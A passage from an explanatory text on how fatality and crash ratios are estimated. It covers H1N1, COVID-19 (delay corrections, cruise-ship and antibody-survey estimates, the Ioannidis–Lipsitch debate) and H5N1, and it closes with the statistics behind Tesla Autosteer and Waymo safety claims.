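The 0.8% also assumes that every death comes after exactly 18 days, which is why Lipsitch and colleagues call the fixed-delay calculation heuristic. If the mean delay is still 18 days but delays vary as much as Verity and colleagues estimated from the early deaths, with a standard deviation of 45% of the mean, u is 0.13 and the reported ratio is 1.3%. With an exponential distribution and the same mean, the reported ratio is 2.9%. Variation raises the ratio because quicker deaths come from more recent cases, which are more numerous while the epidemic is growing.

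### The 2009 influenza pandemic

In April 2009 a new H1N1 influenza virus was spreading in Mexico. By 4 May the country had reported 822 laboratory-confirmed cases and 29 confirmed deaths, a ratio of 3.5%, but surveillance there had concentrated on severe cases. Epidemiologists therefore estimated the number of infections in Mexico from cases among travellers who had left, because other countries were looking for the virus in returning passengers and probably missed fewer mild cases.

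This method gave an estimate of about 23,000 infections in Mexico by late April. The 101 confirmed and suspected deaths reported by 30 April therefore give a fatality ratio of 0.4%. Counting only the nine laboratory-confirmed deaths gives 0.04%. The village of La Gloria provided a rough check. None of the 616 people who fell ill with respiratory infections there died of them, which put the upper limit on the ratio at 0.6%.

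Figures from other countries still left the fatality ratio uncertain. The United States had 2 deaths among 399 confirmed cases by 1 May, and Canada had 4 among 2,978 by 10 June. Nishiura and colleagues corrected for the delay before death, which raised the American ratio from 0.50% to 1.23%, with an interval from 0.21% to 3.76%, and the Canadian ratio from 0.13% to 0.18%. The American correction was larger because a larger share of the cases were recent. Other plausible assumptions about the delay gave American estimates from 0.81% to 4.48%. Nishiura and colleagues warned that the American estimate was probably too high, possibly by chance, since it was based on two deaths.

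*The emerging influenza pandemic* (Wilson and Baker, 2009), published that July, used four provisional methods to estimate the fatality ratio among people with symptoms in developed countries. The estimates ranged from 0.0004% to 0.06%, a 150-fold difference, but all were well below the 0.4% estimated for Mexico.

By 10 July, countries had reported nearly 100,000 cases and 429 deaths. Garske and colleagues put the crude ratio at around 0.5%, and higher in Mexico. They thought Mexico was more likely to be reporting mainly severe cases than to have a deadlier virus. They suspected that the United States was starting to do the same, because there were now too many cases to test everyone. The share of cases that are reported can therefore fall during an epidemic, and a correction based on the first weeks may be too small later.

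Health officials can estimate the fatality ratio in two stages. While cases are few, they follow every case closely to find the share of patients who go to hospital. Later, they follow a sample of hospital patients to find the share who die, and multiply the two shares. A direct count would require detailed data on 3,200 cases, including about 16 deaths, to estimate a true ratio of 0.5% to within about half its value. With the two-stage method, about 1,100 closely followed early cases would be enough once 200 patients had entered hospital, if 5% of cases needed admission. The method fails if hospitals change whom they admit between the two stages, which often happens when beds run short.

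*Case fatality risk of influenza A(H1N1pdm09)* (Wong, Kelly and colleagues, 2013) reviewed 77 estimates from 50 studies. The estimates ranged from less than 1 to more than 10,000 deaths per 100,000, and much of the spread came from differences in how studies defined a case.

| Who counts as a case | Published estimates, deaths per 100,000 |
|---|---|
| People with a laboratory-confirmed infection | 0 to 13,500 |
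| People with symptoms | 0 to 1,200 |
| Everyone infected | 1 to 10 |

The range for all infections is by far the narrowest. The number of laboratory-confirmed cases depends on who gets tested, which varied from country to country and from month to month. *Systematic review of clinical and epidemiological features of the pandemic influenza A* (Khandaker et al., 2011) found that 937 of 31,980 confirmed patients (2.9%) died in the studies that reported deaths, but estimated that only about 0.02% of infected people died.

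Estimates can differ even when they use the same case definition. *Estimating the Disease Burden of 2009 Pandemic Influenza A(H1N1)* estimates 17.5 deaths per 100,000 people with symptoms in Greece and cites 40 for the United Kingdom and 5 to 8 for New Zealand. Part of the gap may be real, but the Greek estimate may have missed deaths outside hospital and deaths that doctors attributed to existing heart or lung disease. The way deaths are counted also affects estimates per infection. Van Kerkhove et al. (2013), in *Estimating age-specific cumulative incidence for the 2009 influenza pandemic*, combined antibody surveys with estimates of all respiratory deaths from the pandemic and found about 20 deaths per 100,000 infections, twice the top of the range in Wong and colleagues' review. Counts of laboratory-confirmed deaths are usually lower than such statistical estimates.

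### COVID-19 and the 3.4%

Crude fatality ratios for COVID-19 rose during the epidemic's first weeks. Tom Wingfield of the Liverpool School of Tropical Medicine compiled the figures in the table for the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to WHO Director-General’s comments that 3.4% of reported COVID-19 cases*, a collection of responses from British scientists.

| Date in 2020 | Area | Deaths | Reported cases | Crude ratio |
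|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 February | China | 425 | 20,438 | 2.1% |
| 20 February | China | 2,114 | 55,924 | 3.8% |
| 3 March | World | 3,110 | 90,893 | 3.4% |

WHO's Director-General, Ghebreyesus (2020), reported the last figure, which became famous, in *World Health Organization Opening Statement on COVID-19*: "about 3.4 percent of reported COVID-19 cases have died". This was accurate for reported cases, but he then compared it with seasonal influenza, which he said kills far fewer than 1% of those infected. He was therefore comparing deaths per reported case with deaths per infection. The American broadcaster CNBC, in a report excerpted in KFF's *COVID-19 Mortality Rate 3.4% Globally, WHO Says*, called the 3.4% a "mortality rate" and a "death rate", which made unreported infections even easier to overlook.

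Ghebreyesus had some reason to think that few infections were being missed. Several countries had looked for the virus in samples from their influenza surveillance and found little or none. He also cited evidence from China that only 1% of reported cases had no symptoms, but this is much weaker support because people without symptoms are the least likely to be tested and reported. He acknowledged that only antibody tests in large numbers of people could settle the question.

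Most of the scientists who responded discussed both errors. Christl Donnelly attributed the rise from about 2% to 3.4% to the delay between diagnosis and death, and expected a further rise if the mix of diagnosed patients stayed the same. Her group nevertheless estimated the infection fatality ratio at only 1%. Mark Woolhouse noted that some studies suggested 3.4% was about ten times too high, though others disagreed.

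Two weeks earlier, Kobayashi, Jung and colleagues (2020), in *Communicating the Risk of Death from Novel Coronavirus Disease (COVID-19)*, had shown how much each correction could change the estimated fatality ratio. In Hubei province, the crude ratio was 2.5%, and correcting for delay raised it to 18%, with an interval from 11% to 81%. Outside mainland China, the same correction raised the ratio from 0.4% to between 1% and 5%. The 18% applied only to cases that an overwhelmed health system had managed to confirm, so it should not have been read as an infected person's chance of dying.

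Kobayashi and colleagues estimated the number of unconfirmed infections using evacuation flights. Japan had flown 565 of its residents home from Wuhan, Hubei's capital, and tested them all, ill or not. Eight were positive at or soon after arrival. If they had faced the same risk as the rest of the city, about 9.2% of infections in Wuhan had become confirmed cases. Multiplying that share by a case fatality ratio of 5–8% from earlier work gave an infection fatality ratio of 0.5–0.7%. Using Hubei's case fatality ratio of 18% instead would have given about 1.7%.

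Repeated tests during quarantine then found five more infections, and the calculation depended heavily on how the test performed. A swab shows only whether someone carries detectable virus that day, so the shorter the period in which the test can detect it, the more past infections each positive result implies. The infection fatality ratio would be 0.27% if the test caught 80% of infections over a five-day period, but 0.02% if it caught 30% over a single day. Scientists did not yet know the test's detection rate or how long an infection stayed detectable, so the same 13 positive results were compatible with estimates more than ten times apart.

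### How Verity and colleagues reached 0.66%

Verity and colleagues applied both corrections to the Chinese data in a single model. Their estimate first rose and then fell.

| Estimate | Value | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths divided by laboratory-confirmed cases | 2.29% | 2.15–2.43% |
| Corrected for delay | 3.67% | 3.56–3.80% |
| Also corrected for age structure and missed cases | 1.38% | 1.23–1.53% |
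| Deaths per infection | 0.66% | 0.39–1.33% |

The crude ratio came from 1,023 deaths and 44,672 laboratory-confirmed cases up to 11 February. To correct for the delay, Verity and colleagues modelled how many deaths to expect by each date, given when people had fallen ill and the time from illness to death. They also added cases that doctors had diagnosed without a laboratory test. Adding cases lowers the ratio, so the delay correction raised it by more than the increase from 2.29% to 3.67% suggests.

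To correct for missed cases, Verity and colleagues assumed that people of all ages were equally likely to become infected, so infections should have followed the age distribution of the population. Young people were underrepresented among reported cases, especially in Wuhan, where most patients entered the records through hospitals. The researchers treated this shortfall as undetected cases. They assumed that doctors outside Wuhan had found every case among people in their fifties, the age group with the most reported cases per person, and scaled up case counts in the other age groups to the same rate. They then added a further allowance for cases missed in Wuhan. Adding these cases, mostly young people at little risk of dying, lowered the ratio to 1.38%.

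The conversion from cases to infections relied on six repatriation flights from Wuhan, on which 6 of 689 passengers (0.87%) tested positive. At that rate, about 96,000 of the city's 11 million people would have had detectable virus at the end of January, yet all of China had confirmed only 20,438 cases by 4 February.

Patients outside mainland China provide some independent evidence of preferential ascertainment. Countries screened people arriving from China, so they found many mild cases. They found other patients through contact tracing or in hospital. Verity and colleagues estimated a case fatality ratio of 1.1% (0.4–4.1%) for the travellers and 3.6% (1.9–7.2%) for the others. The intervals overlap and the travellers were younger on average, so the way countries found the cases may not explain the whole difference.

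An overall ratio also doesn't show how much the risk of death varies by age. The estimated infection fatality ratio was 0.0016% for children under 10 and 7.8% for people aged 80 or over, so the overall ratio for the same virus would be much higher in a country with an older population. Planners could apply the age-specific ratios to their own populations, which they could not do with a single figure such as 3.4%.

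These estimates depend heavily on the assumption that every case in one age group is detected. Moraga, Ketcheson and colleagues (2020) applied the same approach to Spain in *Assessing the age- and gender-dependence of the severity and case fatality rates*. Men over 80 had the most cases per capita there. Assuming that Spain had detected every case in that group, they estimated that 41% of infected men over 80 would die. If Spain had detected only half, the figure would be 20.5%. Verity and colleagues had estimated a case fatality ratio of 13.4% for people over 80 of both sexes in China. Every version of the Spanish calculation gave higher ratios for older people and, among adults, for men. Comparisons between groups were therefore more reliable than the ratios themselves, though they still assumed that all groups were equally exposed.

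The interval around Verity and colleagues' crude ratio was the second narrowest in absolute terms, but it excluded all three later estimates. The interval for the infection fatality ratio was much wider, partly because the estimate relied on only six positive tests, so the share of passengers infected could have been anywhere from 0.32% to 1.9%. Verity and colleagues expected larger population surveys, including antibody surveys, to improve the estimate. They also made an initial check against data from the cruise ship *Diamond Princess*, where health officials had tested everyone on board.

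## Fully tested groups and antibody surveys: how the early ratios were revised

To count infections without depending on who went to a doctor, epidemiologists can test everyone in a closed group or test blood from a sample of the population for antibodies left by past infection. Researchers did both in the first months of COVID-19. The resulting fatality ratios were mostly well below the 3.4% reported in early March 2020, but the new infection counts also had errors.

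### The *Diamond Princess*

The best-known closed group was on the *Diamond Princess*, a cruise ship with 3,711 passengers and crew. A passenger who had left the ship in Hong Kong tested positive on 1 February 2020, and Japan quarantined the ship when it reached Yokohama two days later. By 20 February, health workers had done 3,063 tests, starting with the oldest passengers, and had found 619 infections. Of those infected, 318 had no symptoms when tested, and ordinary surveillance would have missed most of them.

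Russell, Hellewell and colleagues (2020), in *Estimating the infection and case fatality ratio for coronavirus disease (COVID-19)*, used seven deaths and the 696 infections confirmed by 5 March, which give a crude fatality ratio of 1.0%. Allowing for deaths still to come, they estimated an infection fatality ratio of 1.3% (95% interval 0.38–3.6%). Counting only people with symptoms, they estimated 2.6% (0.89–6.7%). The 2.6% figure is probably a little too high, because some people who tested positive before their symptoms began were still counted as having none.

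The average age on board was 58, and everyone who died was at least 70, so neither ratio could apply directly to a whole country. Russell and colleagues therefore calculated how many people would have died on the ship if the crude Chinese fatality ratio for each age group had applied there.

| Age | People with symptoms | Crude ratio in China | Expected deaths | Actual deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
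| Under 60 | 101 | 0–1.3% | 0.6 | 0 |
| 60–69 | 76 | 3.6% | 2.7 | 0 |
| 70–79 | 95 | 8.0% | 7.6 | 3 |
| 80–89 | 29 | 14.8% | 4.3 | 4 |
| All | 301 | | 15.2 | 7 |

The expected deaths imply a fatality ratio of 5.0% among people with symptoms. The ship's ratio, corrected for delay, was 2.6%, or 52% of that. Multiplying China's overall crude ratio of 2.3% by 52% gives 1.2%. Since about half of the infected people on the ship had no symptoms, the infection fatality ratio for China comes to about 0.6%. The lower limit is 0.2%, and the upper limit is 1.3% in the paper's abstract but 1.7% in its main text.

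The cruise ship estimate is close to the 0.66% that Verity and colleagues reached from evacuation flights. The agreement is encouraging, but both estimates rest on very few events and use the Chinese age pattern. The scaling also assumes that China missed the same share of cases at every age, which Russell and colleagues doubted for children. People who book a cruise lasting several weeks may also be healthier than others their age.

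Estimates differed even for a single ship. Wilson, Kvalsvig and colleagues (2020), in *Case-Fatality Risk Estimates for COVID-19 Calculated by Using a Lag Time*, also used data up to 5 March and put the ship's ratio at 0.6%, less than half Russell and colleagues' figure. They recommended considering a range of 0.25% to 3.0% for the disease in general. The final death count for older passengers was also lower than predicted. Russell and colleagues had estimated that 6.4% of infected people aged 70 or over would die (interval 2.6% to 13%). According to *Estimating COVID-19 mortality in Italy early in the COVID-19 pandemic*, 11 of the 330 infected people in that age group (3.3%) had died by the last reported death in April.

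### Antibody surveys and the test-error correction

Most populations can't be quarantined and tested in full, but an antibody survey can test a sample of people for antibodies, which the immune system makes in response to infection. Antibodies usually remain for months, so unlike a swab test, the survey can count people who recovered long ago, including those who never felt ill.

Antibody surveys have two weak points. One is recruitment, since the people who agree to give blood may be more or less likely than others to have been infected. The other is test error. A test's sensitivity is the share of infected people who test positive, and its specificity is the share of uninfected people who test negative. Positive results come from both groups:

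observed share positive = prevalence × sensitivity + (1 − prevalence) × (1 − specificity)

Solving for the prevalence, which is the share of people who have really been infected, gives

true prevalence = (observed + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Suppose that 1.5% of a sample tests positive and the sensitivity is 80%.

| Specificity | False positives per 1,000 uninfected people | Estimated true prevalence |
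|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0 | 1.9% |
| 99.5% | 5 | 1.3% |
| 99% | 10 | 0.6% |
| 98.5% | 15 | 0% |
| 98% | 20 | below zero |

At a specificity of 98.5%, false positives alone would account for every positive result. At 99.5%, about two thirds of the positives would be real. The negative estimate in the last row is impossible, so either the specificity is higher than 98% or chance produced fewer false positives than expected. Sensitivity matters much less here. With specificity at 99.5%, raising sensitivity from 80% to 90% lowers the estimate only from 1.3% to 1.1%.

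As in the earlier example of a rare condition, false positives matter most when few people have been infected. An error of one percentage point in a test's specificity changes the estimate only slightly in a city where 20% of people have been infected, but it can double the estimate or reduce it to zero where only 1% have.

### Santa Clara County

In early April 2020, Santa Clara County in California had about 1,000 confirmed cases. For *COVID-19 Antibody Seroprevalence in Santa Clara County, California*, Bendavid, Mulaney and colleagues (2020) recruited residents through Facebook advertisements and took their blood at three drive-through sites on 3 and 4 April. Of 3,330 people, 50 (1.5%) tested positive for antibodies.

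The sample was 63% female and 8% Hispanic, while the county was 50% female and 26% Hispanic. Bendavid and colleagues weighted the results by postal code, sex and ethnicity to match the county, which raised the share testing positive to 2.8%. They then corrected for test error under three assumptions about the test and got prevalences between 2.5% and 4.2%. This meant 48,000 to 81,000 infections, or 50 to 85 for every confirmed case. They projected about 100 deaths by 22 April, three weeks after the date of the infection count, which gave an infection fatality ratio of 0.12–0.2%.

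Critics quickly questioned the test's specificity. The manufacturer had found two false positives in 371 blood samples taken before the pandemic, which gave an estimated specificity of 99.5%, with a 95% interval from 98.1% to 99.9%. Another 30 samples at Stanford produced no false positives, which by the exact method described earlier still allows a false-positive rate of up to 9.5%. The statistician Andrew Gelman told The Stanford Daily that at a specificity of 98.5%, chance alone would produce about 50 positives. He added that the data were consistent with a prevalence of zero, although the true prevalence was obviously higher.

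Recruitment bias was harder to correct. The Petrie-Flom Center (2020), a health-law centre at Harvard, pointed out that COVID-19 tests were hard to get at the time, so people who suspected they had been ill had more reason to sign up. If infected people were twice as likely as others to volunteer, a true prevalence of 0.6% would appear as about 1.2%. Weighting by sex, ethnicity and postal code can't remove this bias, because it occurs within each group. Bendavid and colleagues acknowledged this possible bias and an opposite one, towards people healthy enough to attend, and said the overall effect was hard to determine.

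Other researchers reanalysed the same 50 positive results. *A Re-analysis of Bendavid et al* (Bennett and Steyvers, 2020) estimated a prevalence between 0.27% and 3.21%. *Bayesian analysis of tests with unknown specificity and sensitivity* (Gelman and Carpenter, 2020) treated the test's specificity and sensitivity as unknown and got a prevalence interval from 0 to 1.8%, without weighting the sample to match the county. A Johns Hopkins University review, *COVID-19 Antibody Seroprevalence in Santa Clara County, California*, concluded that the data did not support the claim of 50 to 85 infections per confirmed case.

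Bendavid and colleagues revised their paper at the end of April, using 3,324 known negative samples to estimate the test's specificity. The estimate stayed at 99.5%, but its interval was much narrower. *Predictive values, uncertainty, and interpretation of serology tests for the novel coronavirus* reports the revised prevalence as 1.2% (0.7–1.8%) before weighting and 2.8% (1.3–4.7%) after. The journal version, *COVID-19 antibody seroprevalence in Santa Clara County, California* (2021), kept both central estimates and narrowed the weighted interval slightly, to 1.3–4.2%.

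Two of the survey's authors, Eran Bendavid and John Ioannidis, reanalyzed the data with colleagues in *Exact Inference for Disease Prevalence Based on a Test with Unknown Specificity* (Cai et al., 2020). With the original 371 negative samples, their exact method gave an unweighted interval of 0 to 2.06%, so the critics had been right that the first data could not rule out a prevalence near zero. With 3,324 samples, the interval was 0.68–1.87%. They also suspected that most of the apparent false positives were real infections, because those samples came from people who gave blood during the pandemic. If so, the test's specificity was even higher than 99.5%.

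Gelman and Carpenter objected that the revision pooled 13 separate checks of specificity as if the test's error rate were the same in all of them, which the data contradicted. They let the error rates vary between studies. With weak assumptions about how much they vary, the upper limit on prevalence rose to 16%, because only three studies had measured sensitivity and the model could not rule out that the test missed most infections, a possibility they considered unrealistic. With the stronger assumption that error rates differ only moderately, the interval for prevalence was 0.1–2.1%. Chance's *Assessing Evidence vs. Truth in the Coronavirus Pandemic*, which draws on the same work, describes the revised survey's intervals as still much too narrow.

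By then the weighting affected the result more than the test did. Half of the participants had a weight below 0.48, so a minority with large weights strongly influenced it. The table shows about 100 deaths divided by each count of infections.

| Estimate | Infections | Implied infection fatality ratio |
|---|---|---|
| First version, three assumptions about the test | 48,000–81,000 | 0.12–0.2% |
| Journal version, weighted | 53,000 (26,000–82,000) | 0.19% (0.12–0.38%) |
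| Journal version, unweighted | 23,000 (14,000–35,000) | 0.43% (0.29–0.71%) |

The last two rows use the same blood samples. The survey was good evidence that the county had missed most of its infections, but rather poor evidence about the fatality ratio. Its highest estimate of the ratio overlaps with the estimates from China, while its lowest is about a fifth of them, and this range doesn't account for people who volunteered because they had been ill.

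Later surveys could be designed to address both weak points, unrepresentative samples and false positives. *Anti-SARS-CoV-2 seroprevalence in King County, WA* drew households from addresses, though part of its sample was not random, and confirmed positives with a second type of antibody test. For August 2020 it estimated a prevalence of 3.9% (2.4–6.0%), about five infections for every recorded positive test, and a fatality ratio of 0.8%. Its ratio of infections to recorded positives does not directly contradict Santa Clara's much higher one, because swab tests were far easier to get by August. Cai and colleagues recommend a second test for everyone who tests positive because it removes almost all false positives and is cheap when only 50 people need it.

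### Why one ratio was misleading

By autumn 2020, researchers had enough surveys to combine. *Infection fatality rate of COVID-19 inferred from seroprevalence data* (Ioannidis, 2020) collected 61 studies and found a median infection fatality ratio of 0.27% across 51 locations, with individual estimates from 0 to 1.63%. Another meta-analysis, by Meyerowitz-Katz and Merone, found 0.68%. According to *Variation in the COVID-19 infection–fatality ratio by age, time, and geography* (COVID-19 Forecasting Team, 2022), neither analysis allowed for the age structure of the populations it covered, so the two figures are averages over different collections of places and do not estimate the same quantity.

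Levin, Hanage and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing the age specificity of infection fatality rates for COVID-19*, estimated the infection fatality ratio separately by age. The review *The SARS-CoV-2 pandemic* gives their estimates as 0.002% at age 10, 0.01% at 25, 0.4% at 55, 1.4% at 65, 4.6% at 75 and 15% at 85. By these estimates, an infected 85-year-old was about 1,500 times as likely to die as an infected 25-year-old. Levin and colleagues attributed about 90% of the variation in the overall ratio between places to the age of the population and how far the virus had spread among vulnerable people.

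Two imaginary outbreaks show how much this matters. Each has 10,000 infections, and for simplicity everyone is 25, 55, 75 or 85.

| Age | Risk of death | Infections, outbreak A | Deaths | Infections, outbreak B | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.01% | 7,000 | 0.7 | 4,000 | 0.4 |
| 55 | 0.4% | 2,500 | 10 | 3,000 | 12 |
| 75 | 4.6% | 450 | 21 | 2,000 | 92 |
| 85 | 15% | 50 | 7.5 | 1,000 | 150 |
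| All | | 10,000 | 39 (0.39%) | 10,000 | 254 (2.5%) |

The overall ratio is more than six times as high in outbreak B, even though the virus and the medical care are the same. A city that protects its nursing homes can move from the second pattern towards the first.

Deaths were also concentrated among the oldest patients in a completed outbreak in Australia. The state of Victoria went six weeks without a new case at the end of 2020, so nearly every earlier patient had either died or recovered, and the delay between diagnosis and death could no longer bias the ratio. Marschner (2021), in *Estimating age-specific COVID-19 fatality risk and time to death*, counted 820 deaths among 20,344 diagnosed cases, or 4.0%. People aged 80 or over made up 9% of the cases and 79% of the deaths. The 4.0% leaves out undiagnosed infections, so it could still be well above the ratio per infection.

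Infection fatality ratios varied with place and date as well as age. Rickards and Kilpatrick (2023), in *Age-specific SARS-CoV-2 infection fatality rates derived from serological data vary with income*, estimated ratios for New York City in spring 2020 that rose from 0.06% for people aged 18 to 45 to 4.7% for those over 75. For people under 65, the city's ratios were higher than those in most of the other places compared. The Forecasting Team estimated that the ratio fell by about a third between April 2020 and January 2021, before vaccines could have made much difference. A table of risks by age therefore needed adjusting for place and date, and predicting deaths also required a forecast of who would be infected.

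### Ioannidis and Lipsitch on acting early

Governments had to choose their first measures before any of these surveys existed. On 17 March 2020 Ioannidis, who would join the Santa Clara survey a few weeks later, published *A fiasco in the making?* on the health news site STAT. He argued that countries were taking drastic measures without reliable data, and that the reported fatality ratios were meaningless because testing missed most infections. He adjusted the seven deaths on the *Diamond Princess* to the ages of the American population and estimated a ratio of 0.125%, but he considered anything from 0.05% to 1% reasonable given other sources of uncertainty. He thought locking down the world could be irrational if the true ratio was at the low end. Because nobody knew how long such measures would have to last or how much harm they would do, he saw the most urgent need as testing a random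 sample of the population and repeating the test regularly.

Marc Lipsitch replied on the same site the next day in *We know enough now to act decisively against Covid-19*. He agreed that the data were poor and that better data were essential, but he denied that the decision had to wait for them. The number of severe cases depends on both the number of infections and their severity. Both were uncertain, but Wuhan and Italy had already shown that uncontrolled spread could overwhelm hospitals. Slowing the spread would also allow time to collect the data that Ioannidis wanted.

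They disagreed mainly about what to do while the fatality ratio was uncertain, and less about its value. Ioannidis's range held up fairly well, since most later estimates for whole populations fall inside it. His main error was in the share of people infected. To show how small the epidemic might be, he supposed that 1% of Americans would be infected and 0.3% of those would die, or about 10,000 deaths. He presented this as an illustration rather than a forecast, but nothing in the data supported so low a share if the virus spread freely. The United States passed 10,000 recorded deaths within three weeks. By 2023, according to Rickards and Kilpatrick, at least 1.1 million Americans had died.

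If half of the population had been infected, Ioannidis's range of fatality rates would have meant between about 80,000 and 1.65 million American deaths. Even 80,000 deaths within a few months would have been a disaster, so the case for slowing the spread did not depend on where in the range the true rate lay. Waiting for better data would also have let infections multiply. Bendavid and colleagues cite an early doubling time of four days, at which infections would have grown about nineteenfold between Ioannidis's essay and the first day of blood collection in Santa Clara. The survey's results, when they came out, were too uncertain to settle what the fatality rate was.

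Lipsitch had the better argument on the immediate decision. Ioannidis was right that countries needed random surveys, and such surveys later showed how steeply the risk rose with age. His question about the harms of long restrictions remained open. The number of deaths shows that the threat justified early action, but not which measures did more good than harm or how long they should have lasted.

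### H5N1 bird flu

No survey has settled the dispute over the fatality ratio of H5N1 influenza, a bird virus that occasionally infects people. By August 2025 the World Health Organization had counted 990 human cases since 2003 and 475 deaths, a ratio of 48%. Most of these patients were recorded because they were ill enough to need a hospital, which is the usual reason to suspect that a ratio is too high.

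In 2012 Taia Wang, Peter Palese and a colleague pooled antibody surveys of more than 12,000 people and concluded that 1–2% had been infected. If the same were true of everyone exposed to infected poultry, millions would have been infected and the fatality ratio would be a tiny fraction of 48%. Other epidemiologists replied that many of the positive results were probably false. This is hard to rule out because a test with a specificity of 98.5% would produce 1.5% positives in a population never exposed to the virus. Lipsitch and colleagues list H5N1 among the diseases for which analysts have suspected that surveillance found mainly severe cases, but add that later work had refuted the idea. That conclusion now looks too strong, at least for the recent American infections.

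Between early 2024 and early 2025, as the virus spread through dairy herds, the United States confirmed 70 human cases. Most were farm workers with mild illness, often little more than red, sore eyes. One patient died, an older person in Louisiana with other health problems. One death in 70 cases is a fatality ratio of 1.4%. The exact 95% interval, 0.04% to 7.7%, is far below 48%.

Health departments were monitoring people who worked with infected animals, so they found mild cases that a hospital would never have seen, but they still missed some infections. In a survey that the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) published in November 2024, 8 of 115 workers on affected dairy farms in Michigan and Colorado had antibodies to the virus, and only four of them remembered being ill. In February 2025 the CDC reported antibodies in 3 of 150 cattle veterinarians, none of whom had suspected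 an infection.

These results don't show that the 48% was misleading, because other things differed too. The virus in American cattle belongs to a different branch of the H5N1 family from the viruses that caused most of the earlier deaths in Asia and Egypt. Milk splashed in the eyes may cause a milder infection than virus breathed deep into the lungs, and many American patients received antiviral drugs early. The two antibody surveys are also too small and too selective to give a national count of infections. Estimating an infection fatality ratio for the older strains would require the same kind of antibody testing in whole villages or markets where people had died, with a second test to confirm each positive.

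## AI incidents: crashes per mile, news reports and chatbot harms

Most AI harms have no equivalent of an antibody survey to count the exposures nobody recorded. Cars are the main exception, because they have odometers and a crash that sets off an airbag is hard to overlook. A regulator can in principle divide crashes by miles, but one of the first widely quoted crash rates for a partly automated car was unreliable, mainly because much of the mileage data was missing.

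### Autosteer and the missing miles

The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) investigated a fatal crash in Florida in May 2016 that involved Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance package. In January 2017 it announced that the crash rate of Tesla's cars had "dropped by almost 40 percent" after the company installed Autosteer, the part of Autopilot that steers. NHTSA had compared the rate of airbag-deployment crashes per mile before and after installation, whether or not the driver was using Autosteer at the time. It did not publish the number of crashes or miles.

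*NHTSA’s Implausible Safety Claim for Tesla’s Autosteer Driver Assistance System* (Quality Control Systems Corp., 2019) presents the underlying data. The firm asked NHTSA for the data in February 2017, sued for them that June and received them in November 2018. In these data, the rate of airbag crashes fell 39%, from 1.33 per million miles before Autosteer (86 crashes in 64.8 million miles) to 0.81 afterwards (192 in 235.9 million). For most of the cars, however, Tesla had not given the exact mileage at which it installed Autosteer, and NHTSA left many of the uncertain miles out of its totals.

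| Tesla's record of the mileage at installation | Cars | Crashes before | Million miles before | Crashes after | Million miles after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 5,714 | 32 | 42.0 | 64 | 52.8 |
| Two readings with a gap between them | 8,881 | 36 | 22.7 | 45 | 63.2 |
| A later reading only | 14,260 | 15 | 0 | 46 | 78.4 |
| None | 14,791 | 3 | 0 | 32 | 41.5 |
| All cars, including 135 others | 43,781 | 86 | 64.8 | 192 | 235.9 |

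The crash rate before Autosteer includes 18 crashes by cars to which NHTSA assigned no miles for that period. Since these cars crashed during that period, they must have been driven some distance without Autosteer.

The 8,881 cars with two mileage readings drove about 58 million miles between the first reading and the second, which NHTSA assigned to neither period. Without those miles, the cars' crash rate falls from 1.59 per million miles before Autosteer was installed to 0.71 after. Splitting the miles evenly between the two periods gives a smaller fall, from 0.70 to 0.49. If all of them came before installation, the earlier rate would be 0.45 and the later rate would still be 0.71, so Autosteer would seem to have made crashes more common.

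Among the 5,714 cars with exact mileage, the crash rate rose by 59%, from 0.76 to 1.21 per million miles. The usual approximation for comparing two counts gives a 95% interval from a 4% rise to a 143% rise. Quality Control Systems Corp. also fitted a statistical model, in which Autosteer multiplied the odds of an airbag crash by 2.4. The same model implied that cars driven further were less likely to crash, which made the firm doubt even these data. (One innocent explanation is that a crashed car spends time off the road.)

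The reanalysis shows that NHTSA had no sound basis for its 40% figure, but it does not show that Autosteer was dangerous. The cars with exact mileage were only 13% of the total and may not have been typical. Some of the miles before Autosteer also predated automatic emergency braking, so that feature could account for part of any fall in crashes. NHTSA could have compared the cars with identical models that never had Autopilot, but it had asked Tesla only about cars with the package. In insurance records, cars with Autopilot enabled had 13% fewer collision claims but no significant change in injury claims. By May 2018 NHTSA was calling its assessment "cursory", and after the reanalysis was published it told Autocar that it was reviewing the report.

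### Waymo and the choice of human benchmark

Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, records how far its cars drive without a human driver, so the argument is mostly about which human drivers to compare them with. Its peer-reviewed study, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), covers 56.7 million miles and eleven types of crash, with human benchmarks based on police-reported crashes and state mileage data. eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good, Even the Skeptics Are Running Out* lists the main results, including 85% fewer suspected serious injuries, 92% fewer pedestrian crashes and 96% fewer crashes at intersections.

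In July 2026, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers, followed with an independent comparison. *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports 68% fewer crashes per mile in San Francisco, Phoenix, Los Angeles and Austin. Smart Cities Dive puts the rates for 2021 to 2024 at 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers. The comparison covered about 50 million driverless miles and 222 billion miles driven by people, according to ConsumerAffairs (2026). These figures imply about 64 Waymo crashes, so allowing for chance error alone puts the reduction between roughly 60% and 76%.

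The choice of benchmark can affect the result more than chance does. Many human drivers never report minor crashes, and Kalra and Paddock's estimate of the human crash rate doubled when they included these unreported crashes. IIHS dealt with this by counting only the Waymo crashes that a person would typically report to the police. Researchers had to read the description of each crash to decide whether it counted, and the IIHS study, *Rise of the machines*, calls this unsustainable as fleets grow. Streetsblog USA's *Waymo Surpasses The Way-Too-Low Human Driver Safety Bar* (2026) gives reductions of 76% in Phoenix, 71% in Los Angeles and only 35% in San Francisco, and suggests that inconsistent decisions about what the police would record may explain the difference.

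Waymo's cars also stayed off freeways during the study period, while 22% of human drivers' police-reported crashes happened there, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). A benchmark that includes freeways could therefore be too high or too low, depending on the share of human miles driven on them. If freeways carried 40% of those miles, human drivers would have about 5.3 crashes per million miles on other roads, so a benchmark of 4.06 would understate their crash rate and make Waymo look worse by comparison. If freeways carried only 10%, the rate on other roads would be about 3.5, and the same benchmark would make Waymo look better.

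Streetsblog USA reports 81% fewer injury crashes in the IIHS study, but some of that reduction may have occurred because robotaxis often drive without passengers who could be hurt. A prospective passenger would want to know the injury rate on trips with someone in the car.

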